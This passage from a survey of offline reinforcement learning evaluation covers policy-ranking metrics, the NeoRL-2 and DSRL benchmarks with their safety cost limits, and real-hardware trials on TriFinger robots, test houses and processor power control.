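On Hopper, multiplying the errors by the differences between the networks' values was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that multiplies them by the values themselves. On the D4RL half of DOPE, the gaps between the two methods' variants were small relative to the overall error. Both methods choose the evaluator's network, so the operator still has to choose the policy. The theory assumes that the data cover whatever the evaluated policy does, which isn't guaranteed with a narrow log.

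### Critical Interval MSE

A June 2026 method for robot arms avoids estimating returns. Teams that train robots by imitation often check a policy by its mean squared error (MSE) on held-out demonstrations, which is the average squared distance between its actions and the expert's. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, argue that this average gives too much weight to unimportant moments. A gripper can move a bottle along many routes, so large errors during the move are harmless, but a small error while it grasps the bottle can ruin the attempt.

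The metric counts errors only in critical intervals, which are those that involve handling an object, precise movement near a target, or visible difficulty. A program based on a vision-language model, which can interpret images, marks these intervals in each demonstration. The metric smooths the policy's predictions in the same way the robot would in use, and it allows small differences in timing. The score is the median of the remaining errors.

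Huang and colleagues tested 27 policies on a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks. A perfect metric would have a rank correlation of −1 with the success rate, since lower errors should mean more successes. The correlation was −0.87 for Critical Interval MSE and −0.61 for plain MSE. Restricting plain MSE to the critical intervals, without the other changes, gave −0.78. The policy with the lowest Critical Interval MSE was also the most successful, while the one with the lowest plain MSE had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below it.

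The results were weaker when conditions differed from those in training. With unfamiliar backgrounds and table textures, the rank correlation was −0.66, about the same as plain MSE's −0.68. On tasks absent from the training data, the correlation was −0.69, and the chosen policy's success rate was 12 points below the best policy's.

The team compared four policies on each of four tasks with a real robot arm, once in new environments and once with new objects. The new metric identified the best policy in four of these eight comparisons. Plain MSE did so in two, which is what random choice would achieve on average. The new metric was less consistent on the two tasks where different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. In one comparison, lower errors tended to go with worse performance.

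Huang and colleagues do not claim that the metric can replace tests on real robots, and they warn that it can misjudge a policy that succeeds in a way the demonstrations don't show. This limits its use for offline reinforcement learning, which aims to improve on the recorded behaviour. A heating policy that learned to save money by heating early at a cheap rate would get a bad score, because it would differ from the log in the hours when it did better.

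### Rare failures and missing conditions

FQE and WIS estimate average returns, and Critical Interval MSE only ranks policies, but a household worried about frozen pipes needs an upper limit on how often they will freeze. Suppose a log covers 1,000 days without a frozen pipe. If the days are independent and conditions stay the same, we can be 95 percent confident that the behaviour policy's failure rate is below 0.3 percent a day, which still allows about one failure a year.

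The same log provides much less evidence about a new policy. If WIS puts nearly all the weight on three of the days, the evidence is equivalent to roughly three days of operation. Three days without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. FQE uses all the records, but it has to extrapolate wherever the new policy's actions differ from those in the log.

If all 1,000 days come from mild winters, WIS has no frosty days to reweight. FQE can still calculate a value for one, but the network extrapolates that value from milder days. Held-out data from the same winters also lack frosty days, so an estimator can pass every check on them and still be wrong about frost.

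Policy selection can fail because of rare conditions, even ones that could have occurred under the recorded policy. Van der Laan and colleagues show that a variant of LSTD-Tournament can choose badly if the candidates differ mainly in rare states missing from the validation sample. A bound on failures in a frost therefore needs evidence from outside the log, such as tests in a cold chamber or a physical model of the pipes.

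## NeoRL-2 and DSRL: benchmarks with delays, disturbances and safety limits

A benchmark's simulator can include some conditions that are missing from a log. NeoRL-2 adds delayed effects, wind, changing ground friction and a speed limit that the robots in the recorded data never exceed. DSRL records safety violations separately from the reward and rejects policies that commit too many.

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) draws on several years of applying offline reinforcement learning in practice. It lists five difficulties that earlier benchmarks mostly lacked: delays, outside factors the controller cannot influence, safety constraints, logs from traditional controllers, and datasets even smaller than NeoRL's. Each of its seven tasks has one or two of these difficulties.

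| Task | What the policy controls | Difficulty | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Inlet gate of a 100-metre water pipe | Delay | 100,000 |
| Simglucose | Insulin dose of a simulated diabetic patient | Delay, differences between patients | 100,257 |
| RocketRecovery | Engines of a landing rocket | Wind, little data | 19,977 |
| RandomFrictionHopper | Joints of the Hopper robot | Ground friction that changes between episodes | 100,105 |
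| DMSD | Forces on two masses joined by springs and dampers | Log from a traditional controller | 100,000 |
| Fusion | A tokamak, which confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion | Very little data | 2,000 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | Joints of the HalfCheetah robot | Speed limit, little data | 18,000 |

The Fusion data consist of 20 runs of 200 seconds each, or about 67 minutes of operation in total. The Fusion simulator is a neural network fitted to records from a tokamak, and a policy can exploit its errors, as it can with CityLearn's temperature model.

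For most tasks, the data come from half-trained SAC policies. According to Polixir's *NeoRL2*, the suite's code repository, these policies earn 50 to 80 percent of the expert's return. Gao and colleagues instead describe choosing policies ranked between 20 and 75 percent by performance. The RandomFrictionHopper data fall below the repository's range. They score only 28.7, and since a random hopper earns almost nothing, their return must be well below half of the expert's. The DMSD data come from a PID controller, a standard industrial design that sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

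None of these policies had noise added while collecting data, so, unlike in NeoRL, a method that beats the data's average return has in effect also beaten the working policy.

### Why a delay makes the current reading insufficient

Most reinforcement learning methods make the Markov assumption, which is that the current observation and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. A delay violates this assumption.

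Suppose water takes three steps to travel through a pipe. The flow at the outlet is 50 and the target is 80. If the gate has been set to 50 for the last three steps, the controller should open it further. If the gate has been set to 80 for those three steps, enough water is already on its way and the controller should wait. The outlet flow and the target are the same in both cases, so a policy that observes only these two numbers must respond the same way in both.

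With this delay, a rule that adds 10 to the gate setting whenever the outlet is below 80 overshoots. Starting from 50, it sets the gate to 60, 70 and 80 before the outlet changes. The outlet then reads 60 and 70, so the rule adds another 10 each time, and the gate ends at 100. A Q-network trained on such readings has a related problem. The same observation and action are followed by different outcomes in its data, and it can only learn their average.

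In Pipeline the delay is 25 steps. Gao and colleagues restore the missing information by adding the flows and actions of the past 25 steps to the observation, which then contains 52 numbers. A method still has to learn that the reward depends on an action taken 25 steps earlier. An engineer at a real plant may not know how long the delay is, and so may not know how much history to include.

Simglucose is harder in this respect because the observation consists of the current blood glucose and 30 attributes of the patient, with no record of recent doses. Two patients can have the same reading even though one received insulin a few minutes ago that hasn't acted yet. Gao and colleagues suggest recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but they didn't test any.

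### How often the methods beat the data

Gao and colleagues trained BC and eight offline methods on every task. They considered offline policy evaluation too unstable, so they chose each method's settings by running the policies in the simulator. The last column contains scores for ACPO, a method from January 2026.

| Task | Data | BC | Best of the nine | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | TD3+BC, 82.0 | 95.2 |
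| Simglucose | 73.9 | 75.1 | BC, 75.1 | 94.9 |
| RocketRecovery | 75.3 | 72.8 | TD3+BC, 79.7 | 84.6 |
| RandomFrictionHopper | 28.7 | 28.0 | MOBILE, 35.1 | 33.7 |
| DMSD | 56.6 | 65.1 | EDAC, 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | RAMBO, 59.6 | 61.8 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 73.6 | 70.2 | CQL, 71.2 | 67.1 |

The nine methods beat the data in 31 of 63 attempts, but by at least 5 points in only 19 and by at least 10 in 9. TD3+BC beat the data most often, on six of the seven tasks, but by at least 5 points on only two.

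Most of the successes were on RandomFrictionHopper, DMSD and Fusion, where 24 of 27 attempts beat the data, compared with 7 of 36 on the other four tasks. These three tasks also have the lowest data scores, so whether a method improves on the old controller may depend more on how good that controller was than on delays or disturbances. The suite can't separate the two effects because it has no version of Pipeline without the delay or of RocketRecovery without the wind.

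Model-based methods were again erratic. MOPO averaged −26.3 on Pipeline with a standard error of 92.7 over three seeds, so some of its policies must have done far worse than random actions.

On RandomFrictionHopper, eight of the nine methods score higher than the data, by at most 6.4 points. Gao and colleagues describe the reward as speed minus a torque penalty, without standard Hopper's bonus for staying up. If the code matches that description, a robot that stands still earns nothing, so a score of 35 would at least mean that the robot moved.

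The disturbance is mild. Friction stays constant within an episode, and the policy observes its exact value, which a real robot would have to estimate. The recorded episodes also span the simulator's full friction range, from 1.5 to 2.5. The task therefore tests whether one policy can adapt to known conditions, but not how it would perform outside that range, such as on an icy floor. RocketRecovery's policy also observes the wind.

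### A limit that the data never break

In SafetyHalfCheetah, the robot receives more reward the faster it runs, but exceeding a speed of 3.2096 brings a penalty of 100 points, about the reward for 31 steps at the limit. None of the 18 recorded episodes exceeds that speed, so the data contain no example of the penalty. A method can learn from these records that running faster increases the reward, but not that the reward drops above the limit, so its policy may exceed it. The robot's speed may also vary within a stride, so a policy could break the limit even if its average speed is well below it.

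No method scored higher than the recorded data. CQL and BC came closest, at 71.2 and 70.2, and RAMBO averaged −422.4. Pessimism probably protected the methods that stayed close to the recorded behaviour, as it did on Hopper, but it also kept them from improving on it.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, the score does not show how safe a policy is. A robot that runs at a speed of 3.1 for 1,000 steps without a violation earns about 3,100 points, ignoring the torque penalty. A robot that averages 3.2 and breaks the limit once earns about the same, if the run continues after the violation. An operator whose machine would be damaged by a single violation needs a separate count of violations.

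### What ACPO adds

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* combines three ways of keeping a policy close to the data in one formula: copying recorded actions, limiting how far the frequencies of actions may change, and forbidding only those actions that the data lack. The ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

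$$e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\; \pi_\beta(a \mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is an estimate of the behaviour policy, $\alpha$ controls how random the policy is, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the recorded frequencies count.

In the corridor that Levine and colleagues describe, suppose the actions in the data are left 90 percent of the time and right 10 percent, the critic values right 1 point higher, and $\alpha = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, these frequencies have no effect and the policy steps right 73 percent of the time. This falls to 23 percent with $\lambda = 1$ and to 0.4 percent with $\lambda = 3$, which is close to always copying the most common action. During training, ACPO raises $\lambda$ when the policy's actions are less likely under $\pi_\beta$ than a threshold that someone must still choose in advance, and lowers it when they are more likely than the threshold requires.

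ACPO scored higher than the data on six tasks and had the best score on four. Its scores total 512.2, compared with 448.6 for TD3+BC and 426.2 for the data. On Pipeline it passed 95, the level at which Gao and colleagues consider a task solved. Its policy has no memory, so given its result on Simglucose, the missing dose history can't be the only reason most other methods scored below 35 there.

These gains are promising but come from only three seeds. On RocketRecovery, ACPO leads TD3+BC by 4.9 points, but the standard deviation is 10.2. On Simglucose, the standard deviation is 12.7. ACPO did worse than BC on SafetyHalfCheetah, so choosing the strength of pessimism automatically did not solve the problem of a safety limit missing from the data.

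### DSRL: a separate cost and a limit on it

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, short for "Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning". Each recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, and the cost is above zero when the robot or vehicle violates a constraint. If $R$ is the total reward of an episode and $C$ its total cost, the goal is

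$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. No amount of extra reward can make up for an average cost above the limit.

DSRL has 38 tasks from three simulators. Safety Gymnasium provides 21, some with simple robots that navigate among hazards and the rest with walking robots, including Hopper, that have to keep to a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym provides eight with shorter episodes, and MetaDrive provides nine driving tasks.

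To build the datasets, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms online under many different cost limits and recorded episodes during training. They then removed some episodes where many had nearly the same return and cost, leaving more than 75,000 that range from cautious to reckless. Unlike SafetyHalfCheetah, DSRL therefore contains records from which a method can learn what a violation looks like. Few operators could collect such data, because they would have to let a real machine break its limits thousands of times.

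### When the higher reward loses

Researchers report each DSRL result as a normalised reward and a normalised cost. They rescale the reward so that the lowest return for the task is 0 and the highest is 100, though most papers print it as a fraction. They divide the cost by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports unscaled results that show how this works. On CarGoal2, a navigation task for a simulated car, the limit is 25. BC trained on all the data earned a reward of 6.00 at a cost of 38.49. BC trained only on safe episodes earned 3.71 at a cost of 16.40. The normalised costs are

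$$\frac{38.49}{25} = 1.54 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{16.40}{25} = 0.66,$$

so the first policy is rejected despite earning 62 percent more reward.

Safety does not always reduce reward this much. In one task, a four-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, and the cost limit is 20. A policy trained to copy all episodes earned a reward of 2,876 at a cost of 175, while one trained to copy only the safe episodes earned 2,871 at a cost of 6. The two policies would look about equal if ranked only by reward.

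### Main results

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods. BC-All and BC-Safe are the two forms of BC just described. CDT is a Decision Transformer designed to respect a cost limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a cost penalty to existing offline methods and increase its weight while the estimated cost exceeds the limit. CPQ penalises unsafe actions in its value estimates, and COptiDICE reweights the recorded data towards the behaviour of a good policy that stays within the limit. Each entry gives the normalised reward, then the normalised cost.

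| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 46, 3.03 | 64, 3.36 | 42, 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 34, 0.75 | 52, 0.82 | 18, 0.58 |
| CDT | 54, 1.06 | 68, 1.04 | 42, 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 50, 3.29 | 74, 3.11 | 54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 39, 2.70 | 48, 3.80 | 2, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 27, 2.79 | 33, 1.12 | −6, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 37, 2.65 | 55, 2.55 | 58, 2.77 |

Only BC-Safe, the simplest of the methods that take safety into account, has an average cost below 1 in all three groups. It still exceeded the limit on 6 of the 29 tasks outside MetaDrive, and its cost on one circle-driving task was 3.38 times the limit. CDT earned more reward but exceeded the limit on 15 of the 29 tasks, often by a small margin, and BCQ-Lag exceeded it on 22.

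On the Hopper task, BCQ-Lag had the highest reward, 78, but its cost was 5 times the limit. BC-All was second with a reward of 65 and a cost 6.4 times the limit. CDT was third with 63, but its cost was 0.61 times the limit, so it was the best acceptable choice.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Q-learning methods to errors in the estimated cost. In an ordinary benchmark, a small error in a value estimate may not change which action looks best. But with a cost limit of 20, training does not correct a policy whose true cost is 24 if its estimated cost is 19. Overestimating the cost makes the policy overly conservative, as CPQ was on the driving tasks.

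The details of the simulator also affect the results. Safety Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical tasks that involve moving in a circle, but many methods stayed within the safety limit only in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Liu and colleagues suggest that its shorter episodes make learning easier.

The DSRL paper also tested methods on flawed data by relabelling up to 10 percent of high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. Several methods got worse, and CPQ's reward dropped sharply while its cost rose. A real log could contain the same fault if a sensor missed some safety violations.

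### Results from 2026

*DexDICE* (2026) presents an imitation method that needs no reward or cost labels during training. It receives ten high-reward episodes, ten safe episodes and the full unlabelled dataset, and has to learn a policy that is both high-reward and safe. It met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks and was the best safe method on 19. The researchers rearranged the datasets and used the recorded rewards and costs to choose the examples, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 table.

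*Certified Safety Curation* presents a method that selects safe episodes for training and issues a statistical certificate when the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise, it returns a conservative selection and explicitly marks it as uncertified. It could certify four of the 15 DSRL tasks tested. Marking a selection as uncertified is useful to an operator because a policy's score alone doesn't show when the evidence for its safety is weak.

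Cost limits also differ between papers. Liu and colleagues averaged each method's results over three limits (20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium). *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses a single limit of 10 for those tasks. A policy with a cost of 15 meets all three earlier limits but exceeds the limit of 10.

Averaging over limits can also hide a failure. If a method produces a cost of 30 at each of the limits 20, 40 and 80, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

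### What a met limit does not rule out

DSRL's limit applies to the average cost over episodes. Suppose the limit is 20, and a policy has a cost of 5 in 18 test episodes and 120 in the other two. Its average is 16.5, so it passes with a normalised cost of 0.83, even though its cost was six times the limit in one episode out of ten. The average may be the right measure for a cost such as motor wear, but it can hide a single bad night that is enough to freeze the pipes.

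Some methods aim for a stricter standard. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes FISOR, which tries to avoid every violation, as the leading method for very low limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents a method that also considers safety state by state during training, but evaluates it by the usual DSRL rule and notes that the results concern average cost, not safety in every state.

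Testing can also miss rare failures. That evaluation used 20 episodes for each of three training runs. If a policy has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in each episode, the chance of seeing none in 60 episodes is $0.99^{60}$, or 55 percent.

Both suites also contain only hazards that their designers thought of and could simulate. A cost signal counts only the violations someone defined, so a driving policy can have zero cost and still do something dangerous. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that seven tasks can't cover the difficulties of real systems and that their simulators are not high-fidelity models. Liu and colleagues call for real-world datasets and for metrics that account for changing environments and deliberate attacks. Polixir's *Dataset Card for NeoRL‑2* lists safety-critical decisions without extensive validation on the real system as outside the data's intended use.

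## Learned policies on real robots, computers and homes

Most papers on offline reinforcement learning test their policies only in simulation, where a failed trial does no harm. Three studies ran learned policies on physical equipment: a three-fingered robot, the batteries and wiring of four test houses, and the processors of a computer. Only the robot study compared several offline methods both on hardware and in a matching simulator, so it gives the most direct evidence on whether methods rank the same on a real machine as in simulation.

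### Pushing and lifting a cube

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) uses TriFinger, an open-source robot whose three arms surround a small arena. Cameras locate a 6.5-centimetre cube ten times a second, and a policy sets the torques of the nine joints 50 times a second. In the pushing task, the policy has 15 seconds to bring the cube within 2 centimetres of a target on the floor. In the lifting task, it has 30 seconds to grasp the cube and hold it at a target in the air, within 22 degrees of a given orientation. An episode counts as a success only if the cube is in place at the end.

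The data come from policies trained with PPO in a simulator. The team varied the friction between episodes, added noise and pushed the cube at random, so the policies would tolerate differences between the simulation and the robot. Performance on the hardware still varied considerably between training seeds, so the team ran the policies from 20 seeds on the real robots and kept the best as the expert.

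The same policies then recorded data on six real robots and in a second simulator. The expert datasets contain only the expert's episodes, and the mixed datasets contain episodes from many stages of training. Half of each weak-and-expert dataset comes from the expert and half from a partly trained policy with added noise. The half-expert datasets contain only the expert half. A full dataset holds 16 hours of pushing or 20 hours of lifting.

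Gürtler and colleagues trained BC, CQL, IQL, CRR and AWAC, each with five seeds. AWAC, like CRR and IQL, copies the better recorded actions more strongly. They tested policies trained on simulated data in the simulator and policies trained on real data on the robots. The results therefore show whether methods keep their order when both the data and the tests become real, but not how well a policy trained on simulated data would control a robot. Each entry in the table is a success rate in percent, first in simulation and then on hardware, with the methods' default settings. (CQL learned nothing with its defaults, so the team tuned it in the simulator.)

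| Dataset | Data | CRR | AWAC | IQL | BC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 95, 92 | 94, 87 | 92, 80 | 88, 75 | 83, 74 | 3, 54 |
| Push, half expert | 95, 92 | 79, 78 | 79, 76 | 70, 70 | 71, 66 | 5, 48 |
| Push, weak and expert | 53, 51 | 88, 84 | 83, 69 | 66, 68 | 53, 48 | 17, 14 |
| Push, mixed | 76, 49 | 9, 30 | 84, 61 | 69, 66 | 53, 29 | 2, 2 |
| Lift, expert | 87, 66 | 80, 57 | 75, 24 | 47, 29 | 64, 27 | 0, 0 |
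| Lift, half expert | 88, 68 | 78, 38 | 69, 12 | 4, 12 | 64, 15 | 0, 0 |
| Lift, weak and expert | 50, 40 | 43, 17 | 55, 3 | 24, 11 | 16, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lift, mixed | 68, 42 | 19, 18 | 41, 2 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Pushing worked nearly as well on the robots as in simulation, but lifting did not. The lifting expert dropped from 87 percent in simulation to 66 percent on the robots, and most of the learned policies dropped further. AWAC came within 12 points of the expert in simulation but fell 42 points short of it on the robots.

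On the real lifting task, no method matched the average performance in its training data. On the real pushing task, CRR scored 84 percent, 33 points above the mixed weak and expert data it learned from. The expert that recorded half of that data scored 92 percent, so anyone already running it would have had no reason to replace it with CRR.

### Whether the order of the methods held

The methods ranked fairly similarly in both settings for pushing, and less so for lifting. CQL came last or tied for last on every dataset in both settings. The other four methods form six pairs per dataset, or 48 in total. Of these, 34 had the same order in both settings, 12 reversed, and 2 were tied in one setting. If the rankings were unrelated, about 24 pairs would have the same order by chance.

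Some of the reversals are probably noise. Each success rate for lifting on the real robots comes from 180 attempts, 36 for each seed, so chance in the attempts alone gives a standard error of almost 4 points when the true rate is near 50 percent. The reversal on the mixed lifting data is too large to explain this way. In the simulator, AWAC succeeded in 41 percent of attempts, significantly more than every other method. On the robots, it succeeded in only 2 percent, while CRR succeeded in 18 percent, significantly more than the rest. CRR led on all the real lifting datasets, including with tuned settings, so a reader who relied on the simulator would have picked the wrong method for some of them.

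Tuning in simulation also brought smaller gains on the real robots. Gürtler and colleagues tuned the settings on the simulated weak-and-expert lifting data, then used them on all the lifting datasets. IQL's average over the four kinds of lifting data rose by 36 points in simulation but by only 10 on the robots. CRR, which had needed little tuning, gained 7 points in simulation and 2 on the robots.

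To test whether noise caused the gap, the team added it to the simulator. The success rates of the expert and the learned policies declined only slowly, even at twice the noise level measured on the robots. The simulator already included the delays. Gürtler and colleagues therefore suspect the soft fingertips and the slight bending of the robot's parts, which the simulator does not model well. Adding noise and delay to a task such as Hopper might still leave out the effects that matter most on a given machine.

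Adding a weak policy's episodes to the training data hurt lifting on the real robots but made no similar difference to pushing. CRR lifted the cube in 38 percent of attempts after training on the half-expert data, but in only 17 percent when the weak episodes were included. The lifting data also contain more useful behaviour than the methods learned from them. The expert reached the target at some point in 87 percent of its real episodes, but often dropped the cube or lost the position before the end.

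Policies trained on the expert data did about as well on a robot that had recorded none of the data, which is encouraging for operators who have several copies of a machine. On that robot, CRR succeeded in 91 percent of pushing attempts and 64 percent of lifting attempts.

Testing on hardware also limits tuning. JumpStart's search covers about 200 settings, with 100 episodes for each. On one TriFinger robot, that would take a week of continuous lifting for a single method and dataset. Gürtler and colleagues limited the number of methods they tested to save robot time. To follow progress during training, they used the simulator to test policies trained on real data, but they warn that the results are too optimistic.

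In a later competition with the same type of robot, described in *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023), teams trained pushing and lifting policies on real data and then had ample time to test them on seven identical robots. The competition therefore tested offline training combined with policy selection on the hardware, which is easier than choosing a single policy from the logged data alone.

### Four energy managers in four test houses

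The trial of home energy managers is less informative about offline learning, although one of its controllers started from recorded data. The trial ran from 11 April to 17 June 2024 in a laboratory at Zellik in Belgium. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, and Ruddick (2026) gives a fuller account in *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*.

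The four "houses" were full-size reproductions of a home's electrical circuit. Each had a real battery, real solar panels and an official meter, but no residents. Electric heaters drew the power that a recorded household and a charging electric car would have used. Every 15 minutes, a controller set the power of the battery and the car charger. The trial compared four controllers:

- The rule-based controller stored surplus solar power, used it when the house needed it, and charged the car at once at full power.
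- Model predictive control (MPC) forecast the demand and the solar output, then calculated the cheapest plan up to the end of the test day.
- TreeC used small decision trees, which a search program had found by trying a million candidates for each run in a simulator.
- The reinforcement learning agent used TD3, the actor-critic method on which TD3+BC builds.

The houses had different batteries and panels, so the controllers changed houses every day at 3 p.m. Each controller spent 12 valid days in each house, or 48 days in total. The team compared the controllers' electricity bills under a Belgian tariff with hourly prices. The tariff also includes 11.4 cents in grid fees and taxes for every kilowatt-hour bought, a charge for the month's highest quarter-hour of demand, and a fixed fee. The simulated bills in the table come from the team's own model of the houses.

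| Controller | Measured bill | Simulated bill | Bought (kWh) | Sold (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | €171.7 | €166.6 | 595 | 91 |
| TreeC | €171.7 | €169.9 | 639 | 142 |
| MPC | €172.8 | €157.8 | 695 | 191 |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | €208.6 | 992 | 458 |

The learning agent's bill was about a quarter higher than the others. The agent sold power that it could have stored and bought power back later, so it bought 396 kWh more than the rule-based controller. The fees and taxes on that extra electricity come to €45, roughly the difference between the two bills.

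### What the learning agent's bill does and does not measure

The agent first trained offline by behavioural cloning, copying the rule-based controller's actions in data from January to March 2024 without using the recorded rewards. A perfect copy would have cost about €172, the same as the original. The agent then learned online, trying new actions in the houses and updating its policy.

Ruddick attributes the poor result mainly to this early stage of online learning. In twelve days, an agent makes only 1,152 decisions in each house. In an earlier simulated study that Ruddick cites, an agent needed about 18.6 weeks to come within 5 percent of MPC's performance, and about two years to match it.

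Two details of the set-up may have made things worse. Cloning trains the policy but not the critic, and Ruddick describes no separate training for the critic. If the critic started untrained, its first estimates could have pulled the policy away from the rules it had just copied. The agent also used a discount factor of 0.7 per 15-minute step, so a saving of €1 six hours (24 steps) later counted for $0.7^{24}$ euros, or about 0.02 cents. The agent therefore gained almost nothing by storing solar power at midday for the evening, which fits the large sales and purchases. However, an earlier tuning study had chosen this discount factor, so it may not be the main problem.

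The team did not run the cloned policy without further learning, so the results don't show exactly how much of the extra €44 came from imperfect copying and how much from online exploration. The trial also did not include CQL, IQL or any other method that learns from recorded rewards, so it does not test offline reinforcement learning. It is still good evidence that 12 days of learning in a house can be expensive.

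### Power limits for a computer

*Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (Raj, Perarnau and colleagues, 2026) used CQL, a method of reinforcement learning from recorded rewards, to control the power limit of a real computer's processors. A program that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory loses little speed under a lower limit, while one that calculates constantly loses more, so the policy has to recognise which kind is running.

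Once a second, it reads the program's progress, the power in use and three measures of processor activity. It then picks one of 16 limits between 78 and 165 watts. Progress is the rate at which the program completes passes through its main loop, so someone first has to add a counter to the program. The reward is

$$\frac{\text{progress}^3}{\text{power}},$$

rescaled for each program. A 10 percent loss of progress lowers it by 27 percent before rescaling, so the power must fall by more than 27 percent to make up for the slowdown.

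Raj and colleagues collected data by setting the limits at random while the training programs ran, because CQL can't learn to use an action missing from the data. The dataset has only 1,291 transitions, about 21 minutes of operation, but it covers all 16 limits, with an average of 80 examples of each.

All the tests ran on one real machine with two 24-core processors, although the paper's introduction mentions several machines. The table compares each controller's average results over 12 test programs with those of the same machine at its highest limit. The last row follows from the average times and energies in the paper. A PI controller is a PID controller without the term for the error's rate of change.

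| Controller | Energy saved | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PI, tuned for each program | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Linux's on-demand setting | −3.8% | 7.7% |
| PI, one tuning for all programs | −109.4% | 19.6% |
| Lowest limit at all times | 20.7% | 13.5% |

The last row, the lowest fixed limit, is the most useful comparison because anyone can set it without training a policy. It saved as much energy as CQL but added nearly twice as much running time. CQL's advantage came from programs that do a lot of calculation. On one of them, the lowest limit added 23 percent to the running time and CQL added 2 percent, though CQL also saved much less energy. On the six versions of a memory test called STREAM, CQL took about as long as the lowest limit.

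The other methods in the comparison were at some disadvantage. Raj and colleagues trained the earlier reinforcement learning method on the recorded data, although its inventors had designed it to learn while running. The PI controller with one tuning for all programs more than doubled the energy use because its power limits kept swinging.

Six of the 12 programs were absent from the training data. CQL saved 27 to 34 percent on four of them, but all four are versions of STREAM, and the training data included two other versions. It saved 1.4 and 8.3 percent on the other two unseen programs. The policy therefore generalised well to programs closely related to those in the training data, but there is little evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar ones.

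The study also can't show whether CQL's pessimism was necessary, because Raj and colleagues did not test the same network without CQL's penalty. Extrapolation error can grow much less when the data include every action, so the penalty may not have been needed.

### Coverage, safeguards and the price of a mistake

The computer had the broadest data because random actions were harmless there. Every limit lay within the processors' permitted range, so the worst choice could only waste energy or time. The learned policy increased the running time of the worst-affected program by 14 percent.

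The houses' logs were much narrower, covering only January to March under a single rule-based controller. TreeC's search used the same three months of solar output and demand, and for one house it found a rule that charged the battery from midnight until 3 p.m. The rule may have suited those dark months, but in the sunnier trial period it meant the house bought power that its panels would soon have supplied. In simulation, replacing this one rule with the rule-based controller's strategy cut TreeC's total bill by €10.5, which brought it below the rule-based controller's.

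The TriFinger data lie between these two cases. The expert datasets come from one policy, while the mixed ones include many levels of skill. A wall kept the cube inside the arena, and the robots checked their cameras and joints at regular intervals. If a check failed, the system switched the robot off and emailed the maintainers. Dropping the cube usually spoiled only the rest of that episode.

One of these safeguards made the task easier. The policies from the simulator had trouble retrieving the cube from the wall, so between episodes the fingers followed a fixed routine that pushed it towards the middle. Only 3 percent of these resets left the cube's centre within 6 centimetres of the wall. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the policies handle a cube near the wall.

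In the houses, a safety program checked the total power every five seconds and could override any of the four controllers. It still failed to protect a main circuit breaker. The program limited active power, the part that does useful work, but the current through a breaker also depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment. A house drawing 8.7 kW of active power and 3 kilovolt-amperes of reactive power puts a load of

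$$\sqrt{8.7^2 + 3^2} \approx 9.2$$

kilovolt-amperes on the breaker, which was the limit. The program would have allowed 9.2 kW of active power alone. The team corrected this halfway through the trial.

Equipment and software faults made 19 of the 67 days unusable, eight of them because of circuit breakers. One battery stopped responding when it was full, and the team needed two attempts to work around the fault. In MERLIN's simulated homes, by contrast, further charge commands had no effect on a full battery. Ruddick does not blame any particular controller for these failures, and a log of normal operation would have been little help in predicting them. If people had been living in the houses, a blown main breaker would have left them without power.

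### Rankings in simulation and on hardware

No published study seems to have correlated methods' ranks on D4RL, NeoRL or CityLearn with their ranks on real hardware. The closest work, on robot arms, usually compares finished policies that learned by imitation, and it uses simulators built to copy particular real tests.

Such studies need a measure of agreement. A rank correlation treats every reversed pair alike, even if the two policies differ by only one success in a hundred. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore weights each reversal by the difference in real performance. If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, the mean maximum rank violation is

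$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} \; |R_i - R_j| \, v_{ij},$$

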